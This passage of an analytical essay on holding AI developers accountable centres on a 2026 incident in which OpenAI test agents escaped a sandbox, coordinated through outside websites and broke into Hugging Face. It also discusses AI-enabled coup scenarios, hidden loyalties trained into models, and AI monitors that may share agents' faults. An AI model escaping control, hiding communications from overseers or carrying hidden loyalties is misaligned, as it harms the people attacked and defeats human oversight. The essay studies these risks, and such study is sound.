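| 30 September | The FTC confirms that it is investigating the industry |
| 14 October | The FTC demands documents from OpenAI and Anthropic |
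| 3 November | Americans vote in the midterm elections |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |
| 18 November | Arizona announces a criminal investigation into the "apparent infiltration" of banks by AI agents |

OpenAI made its discovery on 19 July, 54 days after the first signs, although its staff could examine everything. Responders had linked the June alarm to agents passing messages, but the leaders of incident response did not yet understand what that meant. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

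Hugging Face was faster. It caught the intruders on its own systems, reported them to law enforcement and told the public within three days of the attack's end, five days before OpenAI's admission, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Like the Indonesian villagers who noticed money missing from their wages, it was well placed to spot harm to itself. OpenAI says its security team found the activity independently, but Hugging Face still waited more than a week (ten days, according to Tom's Hardware) to learn who had attacked it.

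### What each check could do

Everyone else learned of OpenAI's role on 21 July at about the same time. What they could demand differed a great deal.

| Check | When did it learn? | What could it demand? | What consequence did it impose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-governance: OpenAI itself | Some staff in May, the responsible leaders in July | Everything the company knew | Withdrew the model, tightened controls and paused some training |
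| Self-governance: evaluators OpenAI invited | After the admission | What OpenAI agreed to show them | A public report |
| State: FTC | By 21 July | Documents and testimony, by law | No formal action by early November |
| State: Senate | By 21 July | Answers by letter, with a subpoena in reserve | Bad publicity |
| State: attorneys general | By 21 July | Evidence, and remedies through a court | Lawsuit not yet decided |
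| Market: customers and investors | By 21 July | Only what contracts and securities law gave them | Some banks shut out outside agents |
| Democratic contestation: press | 16 July, from Hugging Face | Nothing | Embarrassment and new facts |
| Democratic contestation: voters | By 21 July | A new Congress, on 3 November | No separate verdict on OpenAI |

OpenAI's own measures came first. OpenAI (2026) says it disabled and encrypted the unreleased model behind most of the attack, accepted stricter controls that slowed its research, and regularly briefed its board's Safety and Security Committee. On 18 August it announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. After another agent escaped from a training run on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause, until it had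 more safeguards, all other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools.

Anthropic also paused some of its work. After OpenAI's admission, it searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had broken into real organisations. On 31 August it said it had halted outside hacking evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. The six-week delay that Dario Amodei announced in November was its third kind of pause that year.

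The companies made all these pauses voluntarily, choosing what to stop and when to resume, and no outsider had the authority to extend them. Publicity may have encouraged the pauses. On 5 July, when only OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over an internal system, it stopped its hacking tests for two days. The pauses that lasted weeks came after the public knew. By then OpenAI also understood the danger much better, so the timing alone doesn't prove that publicity caused the longer pauses.

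### The invited evaluators

OpenAI asked METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days at OpenAI's offices and that, apart from what they noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment. But according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*, the team looked mainly at 7 to 13 July, did not review OpenAI's own investigation and did not establish when the company first knew of the agents' behaviour. Hawley complained that the investigators could not question the internal model involved in 95 per cent of the attack activity.

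METR had been open about these limits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* points out that METR's review was meant to answer a specific set of questions, not to find the root cause. Even so, it is odd that the most damaging dates, including the advice on 27 June to let the test continue, appear in OpenAI's own report. The evaluators reached their conclusions independently, but OpenAI had agreed which questions they would ask.

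### Which consequences officials compelled

In his letter, Hawley asked OpenAI 16 questions and gave it until 1 October to answer, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. The Associated Press' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another senator, Chris Van Hollen, called on OpenAI to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models. Both were requests, and a Senate committee can compel an answer only with a subpoena. Hawley, a Republican, will lose his subcommittee's chair when Democrats take control in January.

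The FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic compulsory demands of more than 50 pages each, covering safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). On 26 October it also required testimony from Anthropic executives. The inquiry extends to METR, one of the industry's evaluators. These demands came 85 days after OpenAI's admission, and by early November the FTC had taken no formal action against either developer.

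The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said that company logs showed the systems following instructions. The UN panel, by contrast, found that no human directed the individual steps of the attack. Both can be true, since a person set the task and the agents chose how to pursue it. If Ferguson means that companies should answer for whatever their agents do with a task, that makes it harder for a developer to blame the agents.

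Ferguson also co-chairs a presidential task force that ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. Ars Technica found that OpenAI and Anthropic had delayed some such reports, according to Infobae. The penalty for ignoring the order is unclear.

State attorneys general acted early, but on incomplete information. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a model that OpenAI had "released", but OpenAI says the model was an internal prototype it never meant to release. By November California knew far more. Its complaint says OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests, although it had made only 27 incidents public. If the two counts use the same definition, the public had heard of about a third of the incidents.

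California sued OpenAI without waiting for a new AI law, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The state seeks $2,500 for each violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). The penalty would be $200,000 if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, or about $44 million if it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack. The state also wants a judge to order safer practices and make the company give up profits from the risky ones (Associated Press, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*), which could cost OpenAI more than the penalties. OpenAI says California has singled it out for a problem that every major developer has identified.

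The state compelled evidence within three months but had not compelled a change in conduct by the time California sued. OpenAI was accountable to some degree by Bovens's test, because it had to answer questions and faced possible sanctions. But OpenAI itself chose every measure that restrained its work in those months.

The state can act faster than this. In June it stopped Anthropic's Fable within three days, using a power that required no hearing. The Hugging Face inquiries are slower partly because investigators are gathering evidence that could stand up in court, and a company accused of wrongdoing has good reason to want evidence of that standard.

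### Customers, reporters and voters

Large American banks began blocking outside AI agents from operating in customers' accounts, Reuters reported in October. The blocks were voluntary and took effect immediately, but they applied to careful and careless developers alike, and the banks' fears went well beyond this attack. Investors got some information through legally required disclosure when Anthropic warned in its October prospectus that the FTC inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

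Hugging Face changed supplier during the crisis, though for a different reason. It first tried to use Anthropic's models to analyse records of the attack, but they refused because the records contained real attack commands. It then used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Tom's Hardware. Customers can leave within hours when a product fails to do a job they need, but an unsafe test inside a developer gives them no such immediate reason to leave.

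The press could not force OpenAI to disclose anything. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions two days after the company's admission, and that on 24 July the company promised a technical report without giving a date. Executives at other AI companies were also pressing for details. Reuters discovered for itself that OpenAI's agents had used a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites to communicate, and Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI about reports of this kind. The press can therefore act quickly by giving officials something to ask about.

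The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had no power to demand answers either. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes its mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". In its September brief, the panel warned that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could control more capable systems. Voters had to wait 105 days after OpenAI's admission for an election in which AI was one issue among dozens.

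### A name, a stop and two clocks

The break-in prompted a proposal aimed directly at delay. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that organisations give control away by arranging matters so that nobody is in a position to refuse. They propose three remedies:

1. A named person owns each consequential decision. A record made beforehand shows the evidence, who objected and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. The public sees a summary, and objectors' names stay confidential.
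2. A supervisor works inside each developer with an employee's access, but draws pay from a pool that all participating developers fund. The supervisor can stop a short list of actions: starting a very large training run, releasing a very capable model, or letting agents operate outside a sandbox, an isolated test environment.
3. Each developer publishes how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. It also states in advance what checks it must complete before the next step.

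A backlog grows when a team takes longer to check a model than the developer takes to build the next one. Suppose a developer builds a new model every 90 days and one team needs 120 days to check each. The team finishes checking the first model 120 days after it is ready, but finishes the fourth 210 days after it is ready, when two newer models already exist. Rosenbacke and colleagues call such a backlog "review debt". They do not treat the figures as a measure of safety, since a long review can still be poor.

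Developers could publish the records and figures on their own, without slowing down. The power to stop would need a contract and, eventually, a law. Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in its adoption. The authors concede that their supporting theories do not establish that the measures would work.

OpenAI's best opportunity was the restart on 7 July, two days after the company found that agents had taken over an internal system. A named owner would have had to record why it was safe to continue, and might have asked for the evidence that on-call staff had seen in June. A supervisor who saw the same evidence could have objected. But the proposed list of stops does not clearly cover this decision, because nobody at OpenAI chose to let agents out of the sandbox and the list does not include restarting a test after a security failure.

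The published times would probably not have helped either, because the agents escaped while OpenAI was checking them. A rule that staff must finish reviewing any serious incident before testing resumes would have been more useful, because it could have kept testing suspended past 7 July. But it might only have delayed the break-in, since OpenAI's repairs on 5 and 6 July did not prevent it. To stop the break-in, the review would have had to uncover how the agents were cooperating, which OpenAI's leaders did not understand until later in the month.

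My best guess is that the full proposal, with a supervisor and a binding rule, would have made an earlier stop more likely, but publication alone would have changed little about what happened in July 2026.

### A record that could settle it

The break-in shows that a developer with complete access can still miss a serious danger for weeks, but a single case cannot show how long the typical delay is. Hugging Face had a capable security team that noticed the attack and chose to disclose it. A small firm might have noticed nothing, and then most of the checks in the table would never have started.

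METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the investigation, according to The Decoder. To compare the checks, each entry would need the dates on which:

- anyone at the developer first saw a sign of trouble;
- someone with the power to stop the work understood it;
- the work stopped;
- the victim, the authorities and the public each found out;
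- an outsider first compelled an answer, and first imposed a consequence.

The log should include near misses and incidents that never reached the news. Otherwise it would mainly cover cases where some check had already worked. The 80 or more incidents that OpenAI reportedly disclosed to California would be a start, though they come from one company and many may share a cause.

Once New York's RAISE Act is in force, researchers could compare delays before and after another state began to require incident reports, though they would have to allow for other changes, such as the embedded evaluators and the task force's order. They could also use the log to test whether self-governance depends on public exposure. If developers usually stopped dangerous work for as long as it took to understand a problem, even when nobody outside knew, their own controls would deserve more trust than the two-day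 stop in July suggests. But voluntary restraint would need compulsory disclosure to work if long pauses nearly always came after publicity.

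## Whether the checks would survive AI that replaces people

Every check that acted on OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in depended on people who could have refused to do their part, from the engineers who paused the training runs to the lawyers who drafted California's complaint. Rulers also need soldiers and officials to carry out orders and taxpayers to pay them, and companies need staff and customers. OpenAI's employees could restore Sam Altman in 2023 because the company could not run without them, and a boycott works only while customers have money to spend elsewhere. If AI systems did the work that people do now, whoever controlled those systems would have much less to fear from a refusal.

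In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Refusal by officials can stop working as a check well before AI has replaced all of them. Suppose a ruler orders an illegal crackdown that will fail if more than 20 per cent of the work goes undone. If officials do all the work and 40 per cent of them refuse, the crackdown fails. If obedient AI systems do half the work and 40 per cent of the remaining officials refuse, only 20 per cent goes undone and the crackdown succeeds. Officials who foresee this also have less reason to risk refusing, because people resist when they expect enough others to join them, as Weingast argued of citizens. The example assumes that all the work is equally important. If AI cannot do one essential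 job, the people who do it can still stop the crackdown by refusing.

### A small group with loyal machines

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a few people could seize power using AI that replaces people. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The leaders of an AI developer could instead train hidden loyalties into a model, so that it appears to serve the army that buys it but would obey those leaders in a crisis. If that model helped to build its successor, it could give the successor the same loyalties. The plotters could also keep a far better system to themselves and use it to plan, hack and persuade before anyone else has a comparable one.

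The argument needs four premises:

1. AI systems can do enough of the work of soldiers, officials and engineers to seize a country and hold it.
2. A small group decides whom those systems obey.
3. The systems do obey that group when it acts.
4. Nobody else has both the warning and the means to stop them.

The first is the weakest at present, because almost all the evidence of AI replacing people comes from computer work. A regime also has to hold streets, airfields and power stations, and people have to fuel and repair the machines that do this. But the plotters need only enough machines to replace the people who refuse, and armed forces have military reasons to keep buying such machines.

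The third premise is doubtful too. A commenter on the online version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. A system with aims of its own could then keep the power, which would defeat the plotters but leave the public no better off.

### Institutions that stop needing people

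Nobody has to plot anything in the second version. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from the observation that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. About 70 per cent of American GDP is consumer spending, and about 60 per cent goes to pay for labour. The argument runs roughly as follows for a government:

1. Companies replace workers with cheaper AI, and those that hold back lose business to those that do not.
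2. Wages shrink, so the government raises more of its revenue from the profits of AI and less from its citizens' work.
3. It gains less from educating its citizens and loses less by ignoring them.
4. If it pays them an income to replace their wages, they depend on the government more than it depends on them.
5. AI also takes over surveillance and policing, which makes protest easier to predict and suppress.

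States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. They can often buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing the public, so they need the public's consent less. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar changes in law if AI drafts statutes too complex for people to follow unaided, and in culture if AI produces most of what people read and watch. People might stay rich but lose influence, or they might eventually be unable to afford land and energy that AI companies can use more profitably.

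This argument assumes that institutions serve people because they depend on them, that AI can replace nearly all human work, and that competition forces institutions to replace people. It also assumes that votes and laws alone cannot make institutions serve people once that dependence has gone. This last assumption is the weakest. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work, partly because pensioners vote. Norway has earned large oil revenues since the 1970s and remained a democracy. Neither case is conclusive, though. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and its government still needs Norwegian taxpayers and conscripts. Pensioners live among younger people whose work the state needs. No country has yet tested whether voters can keep control of a state that needs nobody's labour.

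*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises another assumption common to such scenarios, that AI progress will continue without interruption. If progress stopped at systems that still needed human partners, the second premise would fail.

### How far replacement has gone

The most specific figures come from a developer, Anthropic, which estimated in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate uses the research organisation Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at the "leads" level, AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI led or worked together with people in more than 90 per cent of the work, but Claude was not fully autonomous in any of it.

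In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic presents the figures as a way for the public to follow progress and promises that outside evaluators will monitor such measures. For now, there are good reasons to be cautious. Anthropic compiled the estimate from Slack messages and other internal records, no standard method exists, and the company acknowledges the risk in having AI judge AI's work, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes. AI can also take over work more easily at Anthropic than at most companies, because the work is mostly digital and the staff know the models well. A person still supervises the 26 per cent, so the figure does not measure how much work would continue if the staff walked out.

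On 5 November, METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026). According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's range runs from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and METR thinks most of the acceleration probably comes from AI doing research. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

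Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the evidence could help other developers. METR had the right to report this censorship and did, but outsiders still have to take its word for the conclusion.

AI can speed up research and still make staff more important. If it makes each engineer twice as productive, the company loses more work when one resigns. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that people reviewing code had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, which gives the reviewers considerable leverage. According to the same article, the company thinks firms of 100 people could one day do the work of 10,000 or more. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which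 wages first rise as AI spreads, then collapse before it can do every task. Workers' power to refuse might follow the same path, so high pay for AI researchers today is weak evidence of how long their leverage will last.

There is less evidence about companies other than the AI developers. According to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, nearly eight in ten business interactions with Claude were automated, meaning that companies had built it into their processes. This figure covers only businesses that already use Claude and does not show how many employees they replaced. In a January 2026 report, Anthropic found that Claude could do large parts of a few jobs, such as data entry, but succeeded less often as tasks grew longer. Models have improved since then, so the finding about jobs may understate what they can do now.

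### Machines that refuse

If AI takes over soldiers' work, it could also take over their duty to refuse illegal orders. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that developers design AI agents to obey the law, even against the wishes of the people they work for. They fear agents that would break the law out of loyalty, like a gangster's henchmen. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want governments to verify that agents obey the law before giving them any official power.

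Existing law complicates the proposal because it imposes duties on persons, and an AI agent is not a person. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) concedes that telling an agent to follow the law is a bit like telling a cow to follow it. He and his colleagues therefore propose giving agents legal duties without a person's rights. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) looks to Spanish law for a similar arrangement, but separately examines whether developers can train agents to comply.

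Even an AI agent that always obeyed the law would not stop a ruler who controls the legislature and can legalise what he wants. The agent would also have to immediately decide legal questions that courts may take months to settle. In the Pentagon dispute, two courts reached different results about closely related orders.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values the company tries to train into its models. Under it, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself", just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, calls this treatment of conscientious objection the most striking part of the document.

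This instruction could cover a seizure of power that is technically legal, but the model then has to judge what is legitimate. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says it is extremely unclear how Claude should act if the people controlling it are themselves illegitimate. A model that only stopped helping them would restore roughly the check that the KGB officers supplied. But a model that also worked against rulers it considered illegitimate would be a guardian that nobody could overrule, even if it was wrong about them.

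The constitution covers Claude's general-access models, but Anthropic says that it also trains some models for specialised uses that do not fully fit the document. These could include models for soldiers, spies or the company's own researchers, who are the people best placed to misuse them.

### Who writes the instructions

A machine guardian needs somebody to write its instructions and somebody else to check that it follows them, so the question of who guards the guardian returns. Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution and lists several Claude models among the authors. Lawfare objects to the name, because a real constitution limits rulers to protect the people they rule, whereas this one addresses Claude. Anthropic can also rewrite it. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is far too early to make amendments difficult, because mistakes will need correcting.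 That is sensible engineering, but it means Claude's duty to refuse Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic wants it to. Anthropic was likewise free to drop its pledge to pause, and did so within three years.

Publishing a model's instructions does not prove that the model follows them. Anthropic's exercise with a model that had a hidden objective suggests that a buyer who suspects a hidden loyalty would need to study the model's weights and training data, which developers rarely let customers do.

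Mistakes or tampering matter more with machines, because copies of one model tend to behave alike. In 1991 each officer decided for himself, and some would refuse even if others obeyed. If a government runs its police on a single model, every copy might refuse an illegal order, or none might. Such a force is a stronger check than any human force could be if its training is sound, but it provides no check if one person has secretly altered that training.

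AI systems already guard other AI systems on a large scale. In August, about 30,000 agents ran at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. According to Mint, an automatic monitor checked each action before the agent took it and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records a week. Other AI systems reviewed these and chose about 50 for people to see. This may be the only practical way to supervise so many agents. But if the monitors had the same hidden fault as the agents, the 50 cases might not include it. Testers could look for such faults by planting violations, as Rahman proposed for human inspectors, and counting how many reach a person.

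### Wider access and limits on use

Davidson and his co-authors also want several independent parties to have access to strong models, so that no small group has sole use of them. The leading public models were close in early 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the top models of four companies within 25 points of one another on a scale based on which answers people prefer. With a 25-point gap, people would choose the higher-rated model's answer only about 54 times in 100. The best model with closed weights led the best one that anyone could download by 3.3 per cent.

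Those scores measure the quality of chat answers, and only for public models, so they gave no sign of Mythos, which Anthropic kept from general release a month later. The important gap for a coup is between a developer's best internal system and what everyone else has, and leaderboards do not show it. Wide access also carries a serious risk, because it would have given Mythos to attackers before defenders had fixed the flaws. A compromise would be to give early access to bodies that check power, such as courts, legislatures and opposition parties, under the same security rules as the developer's other partners. This would help them notice and understand a plot, but it would not enable them to stop an army of drones.

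Rules on use address that problem more directly. A company could require two people from different departments to approve any change to a model's loyalties, and log what its executives ask the strongest internal models to do. A government could buy its military AI from several suppliers and forbid any one official to command all of it. It could also reserve certain jobs for people, such as authorising an arrest or the use of force, even where AI is cheaper. Kulveit and colleagues support compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on AI's autonomy, but they expect such rules to be stopgaps. The more money or military advantage companies and governments lose by following a rule, the stronger their reason to evade it, and a country that obeys it may fall behind one that does not. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment.

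### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think such fears misjudge how technology spreads. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy. It distinguishes inventing a method from turning it into useful products, and both from adopting those products, which is slow. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric power because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more of their time specifying and supervising what AI does, and so to remain in control. If they are right, courts, unions and parliaments have time to adapt, as they did to industrialisation.

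METR's finding is consistent with this view, because a company can invent things twice as fast while the rest of the economy adopts them slowly. But it does show that AI can move quickly into at least one kind of skilled work. The supervision figures are harder to reconcile with the sceptics' view, because a person who sees 50 cases a week out of 100,000 is barely supervising, and the number of agents is likely to grow.

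Slow adoption of AI protects better against gradual disempowerment than against a coup. Gradual disempowerment requires AI to replace people throughout the economy and the state, and hospitals, schools and small firms could delay that for decades. A coup requires replacement in only a few places, such as an army, an intelligence agency or a frontier developer. These organisations have the money and technical staff to adopt AI early, and fear of rivals gives them a reason to. American intelligence and defence agencies were already using Claude in 2024. A country could therefore adopt AI slowly on average and still be vulnerable to a coup.

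The two sides expect different things to happen as AI spreads, and researchers could look for them:

| What to observe | Evidence that the checks are failing | Evidence that institutions are adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes and refusals | Work continues with AI in place of the people who refuse | Employers still have to negotiate |
| Human supervision of AI | Supervisors approve nearly everything, including planted errors | Supervisors find the errors and reverse the decisions |
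| Taxation | Governments follow public opinion less as wages supply less of their revenue | Voters keep their influence |
| Police and armed forces | One office can direct AI systems without anyone else's consent | Several people or bodies must agree |

Kulveit and colleagues suggest related measures, including the share of major company decisions that AI makes and the role of AI in the security services. Evidence on taxation would take years to collect, and governments may keep their use of military AI secret. A developer could measure its dependence on its own staff much sooner. It could send the people in one research team on leave for two weeks, let their agents carry on under the usual automatic monitoring, and record what stopped. If almost nothing stopped, that team's threat to resign would no longer restrain the company much.

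## Whether several checks strengthen or weaken one another

Many people who compare the four kinds of check conclude that society needs all of them. The benefit of combining them depends on whether they miss the same abuses. If each check misses 30 per cent of abuses and their failures are unrelated, only about 0.8 per cent of abuses escape all four (0.3⁴). But if all four rely on the same report from the company, they will miss the same abuses, and the figure stays at 30 per cent. A new check can also weaken an existing one, for example when legislators drop a bill because a company has made a voluntary promise.

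### Auditors, radio stations and voters

Some of the best evidence that checks can help one another comes from Brazil. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors spent about ten days in each place, and the government sent their findings to prosecutors, the local council and the press.

Ferraz and Finan, in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), studied 373 municipalities whose mayors could stand for a second term. The audit came before the local elections of October 2004 in 205 municipalities and after them in 168. Because the lottery set the timing, Ferraz and Finan could compare mayors who had the same number of corruption violations but differed in whether voters could learn of the violations before the election.

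On average, publishing the audits made little difference. Re-election was 3.6 percentage points less likely, which could easily be chance. The effect depended on what the auditors had found. In the researchers' preferred estimate, which leaves out the few municipalities with more than five violations, each additional violation cut a mayor's chance of re-election by 7 points, from a base of about 43 per cent. Local radio mattered too. These estimates cover all 373 municipalities:

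| What the auditors found | Effect on re-election without local radio | Effect with one local station |
|---|---|---|
| No corruption | 6 points lower | 17 points higher |
| Three violations | 4 points lower | 16 points lower |

The effects without radio are too small to mean much, and those with radio are only marginally significant. The lottery did not assign radio stations, so towns with one may differ in other ways, although the pattern held when Ferraz and Finan controlled for income, education, inequality and population density.

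Voters could dismiss a mayor but needed the auditors, who had no such power, to inspect the accounts. That combination may be why published audits worked here, while inviting villagers to meetings did little in Olken's Indonesian experiment. The White House Accord on AI lacks this link between auditors and the public, because its auditors report to a committee of the company's board and need not publish anything. Honest mayors gained votes when their audits were published, so careful developers have a reason to want publication too.

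### A third party with the power to prosecute

A regulator and a company may also settle matters in private. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, explain the danger with an example from the political scientist John Scholz. An agency wants a factory to remove sulphur from its smoke. Each cell shows how much sulphur the factory removes in a year and what this costs the company:

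| | Agency is flexible | Agency insists on every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Company cooperates | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Company evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

In a single encounter, the agency and the company each do better by being uncooperative, whatever the other does. As a result, 75 tons are removed from the smoke at a cost to the company of $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons at $2 million. If they meet repeatedly, cooperation can last because each can punish the other next time. But repeated meetings also give them time to become friends or agree on bribes. An agency that has come to care mainly about the company's costs will stay flexible even when the company evades the rules, and then only 50 tons are removed.

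Rotating inspectors makes corruption harder, but it also prevents the cooperation. Ayres, an American law professor, and Braithwaite, who also proposed the circle of guardians, therefore want to add a public-interest group. Under their scheme, which they call tripartism, the group has three rights:

1. It sees all the information that the regulator has.
2. It has a seat at the table when the regulator and the company negotiate.
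3. It can sue or prosecute the company under the same law as the regulator.

In Scholz's example, the company saves $1 million a year by evading. Evasion still pays if winning over the agency's officials costs $600,000, but not if the company must spend another $600,000 to win over the group. But a company might find a group that is cheap to corrupt, so Ayres and Braithwaite want rival groups to compete for the seat and rival candidates to compete for the leadership of each group. They report that most Australian states had introduced something similar for workplace safety, with elected union representatives who could accompany inspectors and take enforcement action themselves.

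However, they do not want the regulator to be hostile. A little capture can do good, because an agency that gives some weight to the company's costs won't demand 125 tons from a factory that is already cooperating.

The Commerce Department and Anthropic negotiated the June 2026 settlement over the company's Fable model between themselves. Under tripartism, a group representing the public would also have seen the evidence about the jailbreak, joined the talks, and been able to go to court if it thought Commerce had given in too easily. But every member of such a group is supposed to see what the regulator sees, and sharing test results on biological weapons that widely would be reckless. Legislators would have to limit access to a few members with security clearance, and the other members could not then check whether those few had been captured.

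Funding is another problem. Public First Action, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, got half its funds from Anthropic, so it would be a poor choice to watch that company. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme, objects that they underestimate how subtly interest groups exert influence. They described their own case as "purely theoretical" in the article *Tripartism* (1991).

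A legislature can also create groups that will defend regulation. Wansley argues in *Virtuous Capture* that when powerful companies block a justified rule, the best strategy may be to strengthen groups that will profit from the rule later. California's new AI verifiers could become such a group, since they would earn more if audits became compulsory, but this would also give them a reason to support audits that achieve nothing.

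### Companies that regulate themselves to avoid a law

The threat of tougher rules can improve self-regulation. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend that governments start with self-regulation and persuasion and escalate only if companies abuse their freedom. Braithwaite and a colleague had studied 96 Australian agencies and found several that hardly ever used their enormous powers, such as the central bank's power to take over a bank. The study could not measure whether these agencies achieved more than others, so it does not prove that the threat worked.

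An agency also needs modest penalties, because a threat to use a drastic one for a small offence is not credible. In June, Commerce had no specific power to fine Anthropic or give it ten days to fix Fable's safeguards. It used an export order, which led the company to switch off two models worldwide.

But companies can use self-regulation to remove the threat altogether. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in a 2000 article on pollution:

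1. Companies decide how far to restrain themselves.
2. Consumers see the result and decide whether to pay the cost of organising a campaign for a law.
3. If they organise, both sides lobby, and legislators set a standard.

The companies therefore do just enough to make a campaign not worth the trouble. In a hypothetical example, a law would be worth $10 billion to the public and cost the companies $5 billion, and campaigning for it would cost the public $4 billion.

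| | Public | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign, then a law | Gains $6 billion | Lose $5 billion |
| Voluntary measures that prevent the campaign | Gains just over $6 billion | Lose about $3 billion |

Without the law, the companies do less, but nobody pays for the campaign, so the public can still be slightly better off and the companies save about $2 billion. Maxwell and his co-authors show that this can happen whenever consumers know what they are getting and remain free to campaign. They also find that companies cut toxic emissions more in American states where more people belonged to conservation groups. This fits the model, although such states may differ in other ways.

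The public does worse if a campaign is less likely to succeed. Suppose a threatened presidential veto halves the chance that a campaign leads to a law. The campaign is then worth only $1 billion (half of $10 billion, minus $4 billion), and the industry can prevent it with voluntary measures worth slightly more than that. Trump's threat to veto AI bills may therefore weaken the industry's own rules as well as Congress. Lobbying that makes campaigns more expensive has the same effect.

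The public also loses if the companies promise $6 billion of safety and deliver $2 billion. This is a serious risk with AI because a developer can rewrite its safety policy, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause, whereas a factory that has installed a filter will usually keep it. The planned Standards Authority will have no public supervisor to check what the public is getting. People outside the United States could be worse off still, because American companies can prevent a campaign at home without offering them much.

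Even if voluntary rules fail to prevent a law, they may still influence it. Wong warns in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* that legislators who lack technical knowledge may copy the industry's rules and priorities into law.

Anthropic only partly fits the model, since it has publicly asked for binding rules. A presidential veto of an AI bill would be a good test of whether the other companies fit it. If their main aim is to prevent laws, they should do less voluntarily once the bill has failed.

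### Washington against the states

One public guardian can also weaken another. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws he considered too burdensome. He told the Commerce Department to identify such laws, the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge them in court, and officials to withhold some broadband funding from states that have them. He also asked for a bill that would override state laws with a single federal standard, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

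A federal override of state AI laws would leave a gap unless a good federal law replaced them. Supporters of an override have reasonable arguments for such a law. A developer sells the same model everywhere, so the strictest state can in practice set the rule for people who did not elect its legislature. Fifty sets of rules would also cost more to follow than one.

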